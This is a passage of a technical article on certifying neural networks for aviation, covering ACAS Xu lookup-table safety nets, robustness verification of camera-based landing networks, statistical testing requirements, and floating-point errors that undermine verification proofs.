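| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The changes in the first two rows are smaller than that, so the proofs cover no 8-bit image except the original. The third row allows a change of two steps, and Venus proved nothing at that size. The developers had set the classifier's thresholds to balance a false-alarm rate of 20% against an overall error rate of 30%, and proofs of robustness around correctly classified images do not reduce either rate.

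Contest results for image networks have a similar weakness. One set of 100 queries concerns indoor photographs and allows the camera to move, a more meaningful change than independent noise in each pixel. The tools settled 99 of the queries, but the camera moves only around a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. In another set, four tools found counterexamples to all six properties of a Collins Aerospace network with 1.2 million inputs. At this scale, tools can often refute a property but rarely prove one that covers a useful range of conditions.

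### Specifying a runway

The requirement for a landing system describes physical conditions. For example, the estimated position must be within a few metres of the true one whenever the aircraft is on approach and the runway is visible. A verifier works on pixels, and nobody can write inequalities that hold for all images of a runway and for no others. Local robustness is used instead, but it guarantees only that images almost identical to a sample get the same answer, so it does not cover a runway in rain that looks nothing like the sample.

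Slides published by the Topos Institute (2025) divide the full argument into three proofs. The first shows that the whole system is safe if the network's decisions are right in terms of physical quantities such as distance. The second connects those quantities to the numbers that the network receives, and the third shows that the network satisfies a property stated in those numbers. Interactive theorem provers, in which an expert builds a proof step by step, can handle the first proof, which covers the environment. Verifiers such as those in the contest can handle the third. The slides list no established method for the second. It is little more than a change of units plus an allowance for sensor error when the inputs are already physical quantities, as in ACAS Xu, but it is the main difficulty when the input comes from a camera.

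One approach is to train a second neural network as a model of the camera. This generator takes a few physical quantities, plus extra numbers that represent variations in the scene, and returns an image. Engineers connect it to the network that reads the image and verify the two as a single network, which has only a handful of inputs, all with a physical meaning.

The inputs to the contest's taxiing controller are the aircraft's sideways distance from the taxiway's centre line, its heading error, and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. For each part of the input range, the property requires the steering output to stay within a set margin of a simple linear formula. An engineer can then use the formulas and margin in a closed-loop proof about the aircraft's path. Nine tools settled all 60 queries, 59 of them with proofs. Another set of queries in the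 contest concerns a generator joined to a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. The combined networks have up to 68 million weights and biases but only five inputs, and the best tools settled 20 of 21 queries.

These proofs cover only the images that the generator can produce. They exclude snow, standing water or a second aircraft on the taxiway if the generator never learned to draw them, and two numbers can represent only a small part of how a scene varies. Engineers can estimate how much is missing by comparing generated images with real ones, but that comparison is a statistical test on a sample. The mathematical guarantee for a camera-based network is therefore limited by the strength of the statistical evidence for its image model.

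## Checking a network against a complete reference table

Some networks, such as the ACAS Xu networks, replace a table of answers that engineers have already calculated. Engineers can check such a network by running it at every point in the table and comparing the answers, instead of thinking of properties and proving them one at a time. Wherever the network is wrong, they store the correct answer. They then combine the network with this store and a short program called the check module, and call the result a safety net. In flight, the check module searches the store first and runs the network only if it finds no entry for the current input.

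If the network is less accurate, the system then needs more memory, but it still gives the table's answer at every grid point. However, an aircraft is almost never exactly at a grid point.

### Points, boxes and rounding

Suppose a table has one input x and only two entries, at x = 0 and x = 1, both of them "no turn". An invented network computes

y = max(0, x − 0.4) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, x − 0.6)

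and commands a turn when y is above 0.05. At both entries y is 0, so the network agrees with the whole table. Between 0.45 and 0.55 it commands a turn anyway.

Engineers can close this gap by running a verification tool on the whole interval from 0 to 1. In this example the proof fails because y reaches 0.1 at x = 0.5, so the interval goes into the store. Engineers can instead round every input to the nearest grid point before it reaches the network. The network then receives only 0 or 1, so the comparison at those two points covers every possible input.

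### The first safety net

Damour, De Grancey and colleagues took the first approach in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021). They divided the input space into boxes whose edges are neighbouring values in the ACAS Xu table. A network passes on a box if every advisory it can give inside the box is one that the table gives at a corner. If the table gives "strong left" at every corner, for example, the network must give "strong left" throughout the box. If the corners differ, the box lies on a border between advisories, and any of the corners' advisories counts as correct. The table gives a single advisory in 87% of the boxes.

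The full problem has about 36.8 million boxes in five dimensions. The team considered only aircraft at the same altitude and fixed the two speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second, which left 304,000 boxes in three dimensions. They describe these speeds as the worst case "most of the time", so other speeds may sometimes be worse. DeepPoly, a tool that quickly calculates bounds, processed the boxes in about 15 minutes per design. Reluplex and a similar solver, Planet, then needed 48 to 63 hours for the boxes that DeepPoly could not settle. Most of these were boxes where the system orders a turn.

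Christensen and colleagues report that the two designs they selected agreed with the table at 95.4% and 95.8% of points. These figures make the networks look more accurate than they are, because 95% of the table's advisories beyond 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict". A program that always gave that answer would match 95% of the table there. Below 5,000 feet, only 15% of advisories are "clear of conflict". Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, measured agreement separately for the two kinds of advisory in five of the 45 original ACAS Xu networks. The networks matched the table on 92% to 99% of "clear of conflict" states, but on only 57% to 70% of states that call for a turn.

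Each failed box takes 24 bytes to store the upper and lower limits of its three inputs. Damour and colleagues report 974 kilobytes of failed boxes for the original networks, which is about 40,600 boxes or 13% of the total, and about 4 kilobytes for each of their own two designs. Christensen and colleagues report 162 and 39 kilobytes for those designs. Four kilobytes would hold only about 170 failed boxes, which is hard to believe for networks that disagree with the table at one point in twenty.

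Later results from the same project also point to a larger store. The slides *CertifAI* (Pagetti, 2023), by one of the study's co-authors, compare the original networks with three alternatives on the same 304,000 boxes. The check on the original networks took five days and succeeded on 84% of the boxes. The alternatives reached 90% to 94%, and one of them, labelled "deellip", reached 92% in 26 minutes. The label apparently refers to a software library for training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, which would explain why the check was so quick.

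Checking the original networks on the five-dimensional boxes would have taken more than a year. Checking the best alternative took 29 days, and it passed on 93.4% of the boxes, leaving about 2.4 million that failed. At 40 bytes per box, the limits of the failed boxes alone would take up about 97 megabytes. The store was small in 2021 largely because the team had fixed the speeds.

### The German Aerospace Center study

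Christensen and colleagues used rounding instead of boxes, so their comparison needs no verification tool. They built safety nets for HCAS (horizontal avoidance) and VCAS (vertical avoidance), and released the networks, stores and code.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Inputs to each network | distance, direction and relative heading of the intruder | relative altitude, vertical rates of both aircraft, time to closest approach |
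| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Chosen design | 3 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons |
| Grid points the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The team trained each network on its entire table and held nothing back for testing. Normally this would be a serious mistake, but these networks are never given an input outside the table, so the aim is to memorise it.

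To choose the designs, Christensen and colleagues compared ReLU, leaky ReLU and GELU in networks with 2 to 7 hidden layers and 25 to 200 neurons per layer, training every combination five times. They measured the share of grid points that had to go into the store. ReLU consistently had the lowest median share, although general benchmarks often favour leaky ReLU. It was also less sensitive to the number and size of the layers. They attribute this to the table's advisories, which change in steps and stay constant in between, a pattern that suits a function that is flat for negative sums. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

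Networks with three to five hidden layers performed best. Increasing the width beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer hardly improved the median result and made training runs differ more.

The choice of output mattered more. With one-hot encoding, the network is trained to output 1 for the best advisory and 0 for all others, instead of a score for each. One-hot encoding reduced the median share in the store by at least a factor of ten, particularly for small networks. Damour and colleagues had found that learning the scores worked better, but they tried one-hot encoding on only one wide design.

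With one-hot encoding, the network's guarantee covers only encounters with a single intruder, a limitation that the size figures do not reflect. Boniol and colleagues note that ACAS Xu combines the scores when several intruders are nearby. A network that returns only the best advisory does not provide those scores.

Two of the HCAS and VCAS results are hard to reconcile. The study reports that the median share of points in the store was ten to a hundred times lower for VCAS than for HCAS, yet the final VCAS store holds 2.23% of the points and the HCAS store 0.35%. A few badly fitted VCAS networks could raise the average without moving the median.

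Angles pose a difficulty in HCAS because −180° and 180° are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which have the same values at both ends.

### How much memory the method saves

Christensen and colleagues describe the reduction as almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. Both comparisons use the 4 GiB that the real system's tables need, but the team compressed far smaller tables, with 2.15 million points for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS. At four bytes per score, these would take about 41 MiB and 1,250 MiB, so the safety nets are about nine times smaller for HCAS and six times smaller for VCAS.

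Even that is generous, because the chosen networks keep only the best advisory. A plain array with one byte per grid point would hold the same information in 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS, both smaller than the safety nets. Much of the excess comes from the storage format, which uses about 280 bytes per VCAS entry. The team estimates that a 17-byte format would reduce the VCAS total to about 20 MiB. Packing two advisories into each byte of the plain array would reduce the VCAS array to 17.4 MiB.

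The case for safety nets depends on tables too large to store as a plain array. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid over ACAS Xu's full range of conditions would have about 1.2 billion points per network, but they warn that the sizes they report should not be read as estimates for a real product. If the networks still missed 0.35% of the points, and each entry took 21 bytes for five inputs and an advisory, storing the missed points would take about 88 megabytes per network. Forty networks would need 3.5 gigabytes, about seven times the memory of the latest flight management computers.

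Boniol and colleagues compressed the real ACAS Xu tables with binary decision diagrams instead of a network. A binary decision diagram reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the binary digits of the input. When two series of questions end in the same way, the diagram stores the shared part once, which works well here because large regions of the table have the same advisory. Each of the five tables, one per previous advisory, shrank from 944 megabytes to between 1.8 and 2.8. All five together take about 12 megabytes, while by the team's figures a network with its safety net takes at least 65 megabytes for one table. They then checked the generated C code against every entry. The diagrams also discard the scores, but for a single intruder they match the table exactly and leave no learned component to certify, so a proposal to use a safety net for this task would have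 to justify the network.

### What exact agreement covers

Jia and Rinard (2021) showed in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* how quick the comparison can be when the system rounds its inputs. They ran a network at all 860,672 grid points of a modified HCAS table in under a second on one processor core. ReluVal, a verification tool, took 171 seconds to prove one property of the larger of their two networks. Once an engineer has all the outputs, checking another property takes almost no extra time.

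They also point out that engineers can run the comparison on the program that will fly, which takes its rounding errors into account. Where a network's two best scores are nearly equal, another processor may round differently and choose the other advisory. A safety net built on a workstation would then lack an entry that the aircraft needs, so the developer has to repeat the comparison on the aircraft's own computer.

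Checking the network against every entry in the table gives stronger evidence than any test on a sample. Once inputs are rounded to the table's entries, there is no new data inside the permitted range, so nobody has to estimate how the network will perform on it. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective on generalisation with an error of exactly zero. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues, 2022) sets out a fuller certification argument for ACAS Xu, written to fit the draft standard for machine learning.

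The zero applies only to points on the grid, however. HCAS directions are 9 degrees apart, so rounding can shift an intruder's direction by up to 4.5 degrees. At 20,000 feet that is a sideways error of nearly 1,600 feet, in a system meant to prevent aircraft from passing within 500 feet of each other. The original system interpolates between neighbouring entries. Jia and Rinard cite simulations in which using the nearest entry still gave effective advisories, so the rounding may be acceptable, but the exhaustive comparison provides no evidence of that. Checking boxes avoids the problem but requires long computations and a looser rule on the borders.

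Agreement with the table at each step also does not show that the aircraft will avoid a collision. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) started from every possible collision and worked backwards one second at a time, running the networks on rounded inputs. Within a minute, this analysis found encounters that also end in a collision when the original networks run on unrounded inputs, even with perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight. In one, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. A safety net would prevent that collision only if the table gives better advice there. In another, the network ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but the aircraft was too slow to escape, so a more faithful copy of the table would probably not have helped.

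### Errors in the table

A safety net treats the table as the specification, so it reproduces any errors in it. Boniol and colleagues used their diagrams to check the real tables against the ten ACAS Xu properties from the previous section, and four properties failed in at least one of the five tables. Property 5, which calls for "strong right" when an intruder is near and approaching from the left, had been proved for one network, but it fails in the tables that apply after a weak or strong right turn. Property 8 holds in the table, so a safety net would have corrected the network's violation of it.

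The failures do not necessarily mean that the tables are dangerous, because some properties may be too strict, as property 2 was. Other evidence comes from *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, which derives and proves the conditions under which an ACAS X advisory is safe, and reports cases in which the version of ACAS X then under development gave advisories that conflict with them. Deciding whether the table or the property is wrong is a matter of validation. Damour and colleagues rely on the table's status as part of an accepted standard, but they also planned simulations to compare how the two systems behave in whole encounters.

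### Why the method does not extend to cameras

The method works only if engineers can calculate the correct output for any combination of input values, and if the network has few enough inputs to test every combination. Each additional input with ten possible values makes the table ten times larger. Engineers can calculate the correct outputs for Airbus's stress-prediction network, but the network has 216 inputs, and a table with only two values for each would have about 10⁶⁵ entries.

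A complete reference table cannot be built for a network that finds a runway in a camera image. Even with rounded pixel values, there are far too many possible images, and no formula gives the right answer for an arbitrary one. A safety net could still cover a later stage, such as one that turns an estimated position into a steering command. It would reproduce the table's command for the position it received, even if the camera network had estimated that position incorrectly. Detecting that error requires a monitor that can check an input or an output without a known right answer.

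## Statistical evidence from test data

Engineers have neither a complete reference table nor a full written requirement for a network that finds a runway in camera images, but they can collect images, have people mark where the runway is, and count how often the network locates the runway incorrectly. That count applies only to those images, so a claim about future flights needs a statistical argument. The strength of that argument depends mostly on how the engineers chose the images.

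### Data in place of a specification

Since a frozen network is deterministic, the element of chance in its failures comes from the inputs it happens to meet. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines the probability of failure accordingly:

failure probability = the sum of P(x) over every input x that the network gets wrong

where P(x) is how often x occurs in operation. The faulty network from the earlier sections exceeds its limit on 12% of the input square. If every point in the square is equally likely, its failure probability is 12%. If the two inputs are sensor readings that never differ by more than 0.1, it never fails, and the probability is 0. The weights are the same in both cases, so a failure rate means nothing without the conditions of use.

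The argument from test data to flight has five steps:

1. The operational design domain (ODD) lists the conditions of use and how often each occurs.
2. The test images are an independent random sample from those conditions.
3. The labels on the images are right.
4. Nobody used the test images to build the network.
5. The network's error rate on the images, plus a margin for the luck of the draw, is below the permitted rate.

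Only the last step is arithmetic. Engineers have to support the other four with records of where the data came from.

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023), from the autonomous-flight company Xwing, proposes a separate certification dataset. This data should come at least from different flights than the training data, and ideally from an independent party. Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so if one is in the training set and the other in the test set, the network can score well by memorising. Xwing's tools record every version of every dataset, so an auditor can check that no test image was used in training.

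Reusing a test set can also make its results less reliable. A developer who tries 100 candidate networks on the same images and keeps the best will choose one whose score is partly due to chance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau et al., 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Zurich company Daedalean, therefore places model selection before the test set is used, and allows several models to be tried on that set only under careful control.

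Labels can be less reliable than they seem. Gariel and colleagues take their initial labels for other aircraft from radar and from the positions that aircraft broadcast, which are not always accurate, and people can then refine the labels. An engineer who rechecks only the images where the network and the label disagree will miss those where both are wrong in the same way.

### Completeness and representativeness

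A dataset is complete if it covers all the conditions in the operational design domain (ODD), and representative if those conditions appear in it about as often as in operation. These aims conflict when the dataset's size is limited. Suppose snow covers the runway on one approach in 1,000. A representative set of 10,000 images contains about ten with snow. If the network misses the runway in half of them, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. Even if it finds the runway in all ten, it could still fail in a quarter of snow images.

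The remedy is to collect many more snow images than chance would supply, measure the error rate separately for each condition, and weight the results:

overall error rate = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + …

Each r is the error rate in one condition and each w is that condition's share of operation. The weights cannot come from the dataset because snow is now over-represented in it. Gariel and colleagues ask the applicant to list all the external conditions the aircraft may meet and their expected proportions. They also want separate limits for important situations, such as an intruder at close range. In a small trial, they split 379 test images of other aircraft into four distance bands of about 375 metres each. Average precision, a combined score for missed and false detections, was 79% overall and fell with distance. An average of 95 images per band is enough to reveal a trend but too few to support a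 strict limit.

Developers can also measure coverage of the ODD directly. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes how Daedalean did this in a project with the FAA on a camera-based landing aid. Daedalean divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 boxes, and found training or validation images in about 700. The empty boxes were mostly dangerous positions, such as a steep approach far to one side, where data is hard to gather and a pilot would badly need correct guidance.

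The 70% coverage depends heavily on the size of the boxes. With one interval per parameter, coverage is 100% by definition. Dividing eight parameters instead of three into ten intervals each would give 100 million boxes, almost all of them empty. Simple counts of other conditions were just as useful, because they showed that the team needed more images of poor weather, desert backgrounds and runways wider than 50 metres.

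EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find better methods. Its final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis, concludes that data quality management is at "a low degree of maturity". The team identified more than fifteen factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and tried the most promising methods on tables, images and speech. None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, and all required expert interpretation. One of the main difficulties was finding reliable information on how often each condition occurs in operation, which the weights in the formula above depend on. The team recommends combining several methods, before and after training, and asking developers to at least document what they did and why.

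### How many trials a target needs

Suppose that the sampling is perfect and the network passes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 100 trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3%. The same rule works for failures per hour. The last column of the table assumes 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

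| Permitted failures per hour | Worst effect | Failure-free hours needed | One aircraft flying without a break | 100 aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months | 4 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | Major | 300,000 | 34 years | 1 year |
| 1 in 10 million | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years | 100 years |
| 1 in a billion | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 10,000 years |

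Which row applies depends on how the system is used. Balduzzi and colleagues grade undetected wrong landing guidance as major if the system only advises a pilot, and as catastrophic if it lands the aircraft by itself. The same network would need 300,000 failure-free hours to advise a pilot and 3 billion to land the aircraft.

If a network runs for 300,000 test hours without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that it fails less than once per 100,000 hours. A network that fails exactly once per 100,000 hours on average has only a 5% chance of passing this test. To have a 90% chance of passing, its failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the target. If one failure occurs during testing, the developer needs about 474,000 hours in total to support the same claim.

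In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing ordinary software cannot measure failure rates as low as life-critical systems need. They also rejected running several independently written programs and multiplying their failure rates, because showing that the programs fail independently would take the same infeasible amount of testing. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. If engineers know only that a program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours after testing it for a few thousand, they must already have strong reasons to trust it.

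For software, aviation usually relies on the work required at each assurance level instead of a failure rate. This approach is less convincing for a neural network, because code reviews and coverage reveal little about it. Pai expects regulators to require developers to assign numerical safety targets to learned components, as they already do for hardware.

Retraining a neural network can change every weight, so the old network's flight hours are not evidence about the new one. After a small correction to conventional software, by contrast, engineers can often argue that most of the program is unaffected and keep much of their earlier evidence. Developers can replay recorded images through the retrained network overnight, but if they retrained it to fix failures on those images, the images no longer give a fair test.

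Neural networks have an advantage in statistical testing because many make mistakes often enough to measure. A few thousand independent images are enough to measure an error rate near 10%, and an error rate that high may be acceptable if other parts of the system tolerate the errors.

### Why a million video frames are not a million trials

The 3/n rule requires independent trials, and consecutive video frames are not independent. If low sun hides the runway in one frame, it will probably hide it in the next. Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long their network's errors stayed correlated. The network estimates six quantities describing the runway's position in the image. For the five whose figures they list, the average over the training approaches ranged from 2.7 to 3.5 seconds. On one validation approach, the error in one quantity stayed correlated for 6 seconds.

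The team estimated that collecting a million test images at six frames a second would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and that labelling them would then take 20 people about six weeks. If only one image every 3 seconds counts as independent, those 46 hours yield about 55,000 independent samples. At 30 frames a second, the team could collect a million images in 9 hours, but only about 11,000 of them would be independent.

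Even 55,000 is an overestimate, because some errors last much longer than 3 seconds. The network's errors were consistently biased on one runway in the validation set, most likely because the training data contained too little similar data. The team left this runway out when calculating its statistical guarantees so that the bias would not distort the later analysis. The guarantees therefore apply only to runways like the ones that remained.

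In a test of whether the network copes with new runways, each runway counts as one trial. Testing it on 30 randomly chosen runways without a problem would show only that fewer than about 10% of runways cause problems. Likewise, 46 hours of video contain about 2,000 approaches if each lasts 80 seconds. If the network guided all of them correctly, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate would be about 1 in 700 approaches.

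### Generalisation bounds

Machine-learning theory deals with the gap between a network's error on the data at hand and its error on new data. A generalisation bound is a statistical limit on this gap. Balduzzi and colleagues give the typical form:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

- E_in is the average error on the data at hand.
- E_out is the average error over everything the network could meet in operation, weighted by how often it occurs.
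- ε is the largest gap that the bound tolerates.
- δ is the chance that the data were an unlucky draw, so that the bound does not hold.

With δ at 0.001, the developer can say with 99.9% confidence that the average error in operation is at most E_in + ε, the error measured on the sample plus a margin. This bounds only the average, so all the errors could still occur in one kind of weather.

EASA and Daedalean proposed this approach for aviation in a joint 2020 report, which EASA called a first major step towards defining learning assurance. In their scheme, careful data management, good measured performance and a generalisation bound together imply a performance guarantee in flight. Their second report, finished in 2021, adds that the guarantee holds only while the inputs in flight resemble the development data, so the aircraft has to check for inputs that differ from it.

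Developers can calculate ε in two ways. One uses only the number of independent test samples, and a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number needed:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2·ε²)

Pai applies the formula to a network that detects airport signs. The system can tolerate a true miss rate of 12.4%, and the network must miss at most 10% of signs in tests. Pai sets ε to half the difference, 0.012, and δ to 0.001, which requires 26,393 independent images. The formula is pessimistic because it assumes nothing about how errors are distributed; an approximation based on the normal distribution would require about 6,800. If the developer compared 100 candidate networks on the test set, the safe version of the formula divides δ by 100, which raises the requirement from 26,393 to about 42,000.

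Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to rare failures because halving the error margin ε quadruples the required number of trials n. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 failure-free trials under the 3/n rule and about 15 billion under Hoeffding's inequality.

Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate a similar calculation for their landing aid, expressing each error as a multiple of the network's own estimate of its uncertainty. They assume a hypothetical set of a million test images, "for the sake of the example (and optimistically)", and take the error figures from their validation set. This many images would fix the average error for all six quantities to within about 0.03, with 99.99999% confidence. If errors persist for 3 seconds, the margin grows to about 0.12.

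The other way of calculating ε uses the structure of the network and its training. Good training results are weaker evidence for a very flexible network, which can memorise its training data, than for a simple one, which has to find real patterns. The resulting bounds need no test data, but they are usually useless for large networks, which often have more weights than training examples. Classical formulas then allow an error larger than the maximum possible. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a newer method that guaranteed just over 5% accuracy for a photograph classifier whose measured accuracy was 65%. They recommend using test data for the performance figure and the structural bounds to spot networks that are too complex for their data.

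MLEAP tested generalisation bounds on practice problems and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control instructions, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and reproducing the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance tables. According to the project's summary, EASA's *MLEAP*, the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. Their behaviour also varied between network architectures, and some measures based on the size of the weights gave better scores to networks that generalised worse. Formal proof also works best on small networks, so engineers have the least need for the bounds where they work best. The MLEAP team advises developers to supplement them with hypothesis tests, simulations and an analysis of the remaining errors.

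### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A different approach estimates how close the network comes to failing and extrapolates from that. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate based on this approach. An authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A sampling tool called RoMA then estimates whether the network meets the limit, without access to the network's weights.

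RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of one input and records, for each copy, the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and applies a mathematical transformation if they do not. Once the scores fit, RoMA uses the distribution to estimate how often a wrong answer's confidence would exceed a set level, even if that never happened in the sample. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for randomly chosen inputs of one category, averages the results and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error of the average.

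Levy and Perl report that RoMA's estimates for the ACAS Xu networks differed by less than 1% from exact counts by a formal method. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the formal method took hours and timed out on slightly larger networks.

That is good evidence for RoMA as a quick measure of fairly common failures, but agreement to within 1% cannot support a claim about one failure in a billion, which depends on the far end of the curve, where there are no samples. If the limit lies six standard deviations above the average score, a normally distributed score exceeds it about once in a billion tries, but a score with slightly heavier tails (Student's t with ten degrees of freedom) exceeds it about once in 38,000. A few hundred samples often cannot distinguish the two distributions. Levy and Perl name the assumption of a normal distribution as the method's main limitation and note that it does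 not hold for every kind of input. RoMA also examines only small changes to inputs that the developer already has, so it cannot show how the network will handle a runway unlike any in the dataset.

### From errors per image to failures per flight

A neural network that reads camera images makes too many mistakes for its raw output to meet a flight safety target, so designers combine its results from many images. For a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign, Pai works backwards from a safety target to the error rate the network may have.

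1. The safety assessment grades a failure of the warning as minor, which allows 1 failure in 1,000 flight hours.
2. The engineers divide this allowance among the parts of the system. The network and its confirmation software may miss a sign on at most 2 taxi operations in 10,000.
3. The aircraft's speed, its braking and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images before the warning has to sound.
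4. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of the 12 images, so the system fails if the network misses it in 7 or more.

If each image is an independent trial with miss rate p, the probability of failure is

P(failure) = the sum, for k from 7 to 12, of C(12, k)·pᵏ·(1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. At p = 0.1 the result is about 5 in 100,000, four times better than the target. At p = 0.124 it just meets the target. A network that misses one sign in ten images can therefore be good enough, provided that the misses are independent.

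Misses on the 12 images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges, because the images show the same sign from almost the same place. Suppose a network misses signs in only 1% of images, ten times better than required, but all its misses fall on the 1% of taxi operations with the worst light. It then fails on 1 taxi operation in 100, which is 50 times the permitted rate.

Pai defends using the independence assumption to set requirements but rejects using it to verify them. The finished system has to meet all the requirements, including the one for whole taxi operations, on real, correlated image sequences. This condition is essential because the invented network above would pass a check on single images. By the 3/n rule, checking the requirement for whole taxi operations directly takes 15,000 independent encounters with a sign and no missed warning. This is a large but feasible test programme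 for a failure with minor effects. A failure with major effects has a permitted rate 100 times lower, so it would need about 1.5 million encounters.

Balduzzi and colleagues make a similar calculation for runway tracking. Their tracker keeps following a runway through short gaps and gives up only after a set number of consecutive misses. They assume a miss rate of 10% per frame, six frames a second and a track that lasts five minutes. If the tracker gives up after five misses in a row, the probability of losing the runway is 1.6%. If it waits for ten, the probability drops to about 1.6 in 10 million.

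This calculation again treats frames as independent, which the team says a complete assessment would have to correct. If the overall miss rate were still 10% but each miss had a 50% chance of being followed by another, bursts of misses would last only two frames on average, or a third of a second. Yet the probability of ten misses in a row within five minutes would rise to about 16%, a million times higher than with independent frames. Ten frames take 1.7 seconds, while errors in the position estimates persisted for about 3 seconds. The team did not publish how long runway misses persist, which would determine whether a ten-frame limit is useful.

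Designers can lengthen the gap that the tracker tolerates, but the system has to guess where the runway is during that gap. They can also pass the position estimates through a Kalman filter, a standard method that combines each new measurement with a prediction from the aircraft's motion. In Daedalean's simulations, the filter greatly reduced the noise in the estimated position. The simulated errors were independent from one frame to the next, so the filter could average them out. It would not remove an error that lasts for the whole approach.

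Filtering over time works least well against real objects that look like runways. Random false detections rarely appear in the same place from frame to frame, so a tracker that requires several in a row will reject most of them. A stretch of road, however, stays in place and can be misidentified in every frame. The false detections in Daedalean's flight tests were of this kind, mostly because of gaps in the training data.

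## From the trained model to the aircraft computer

The proof that y never exceeds 1 is about the trained network as a mathematical function, and test results usually come from the copy that runs in the training software. The aircraft instead runs a program that engineers produce from the trained network in several steps, each of which can change the network's outputs.

| Step | What can change |
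|---|---|
| Training software, often on a graphics processor | The order of additions can vary, so even the reference answers can differ slightly between runs |
| Export to a model description, a file that lists the operations and weights | The exporter may substitute one operation for another or leave out details |
| Code generation | The generated code may add up the same numbers in another order |
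| Reduction to low-precision numbers | Weights and neuron outputs lose digits, and values outside the permitted range get cut off |
| Compilation for the aircraft's processor | The compiler may reorder operations or merge two into one |

### How rounding changes an answer

Most networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The processor rounds the result of each addition and multiplication to a number it can store. From 16,777,216 (2²⁴) up to twice that, the format holds only even whole numbers. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is therefore 0 if the processor works from left to right, and 1 if it does the subtraction first.

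Rounding can break a property that is true in exact arithmetic. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a case where its 32-bit version decreases. The program returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286, because the program rounds the second denominator up.

In the invented network, y is at most 1 and the limit is 1.2. The requirement therefore still holds if the program's output stays within 0.2 of the model's at every point of the input square. An engineer can check this by hand for 32-bit numbers. The program can round when it calculates x1 − x2, x1 + x2 and the final sum, and the three errors add up to at most 0.00000012, which is less than a millionth of the 0.2 margin.

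The error depends on the weights as well as on the number format. Suppose the network had one more neuron, h3 = max(0, h1 + h2 + 16,777,218), and the output were y = h3 − 16,777,218. In exact arithmetic this is the same function, and the proof that y never exceeds 1 still holds. But at (1, 0) the program adds 1 to 16,777,218. It cannot store the odd number 16,777,219, so it rounds to 16,777,220 and returns y = 2. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would miss the error.

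### Proofs that failed on real programs

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, produced such failures in trained image classifiers. They used the verifier MIPVerify, which can prove that no small change to an image alters its label. They dimmed each image until the verifier could only just complete the proof, then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label. They applied that change, added random noise of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, and ran the classifier with five standard implementations of its arithmetic. In 82 of 320 attempts, the program gave a different label to an image that the proof covered. Winograd convolution, a fast but less accurate method of calculation, accounted for 32 of the 82.

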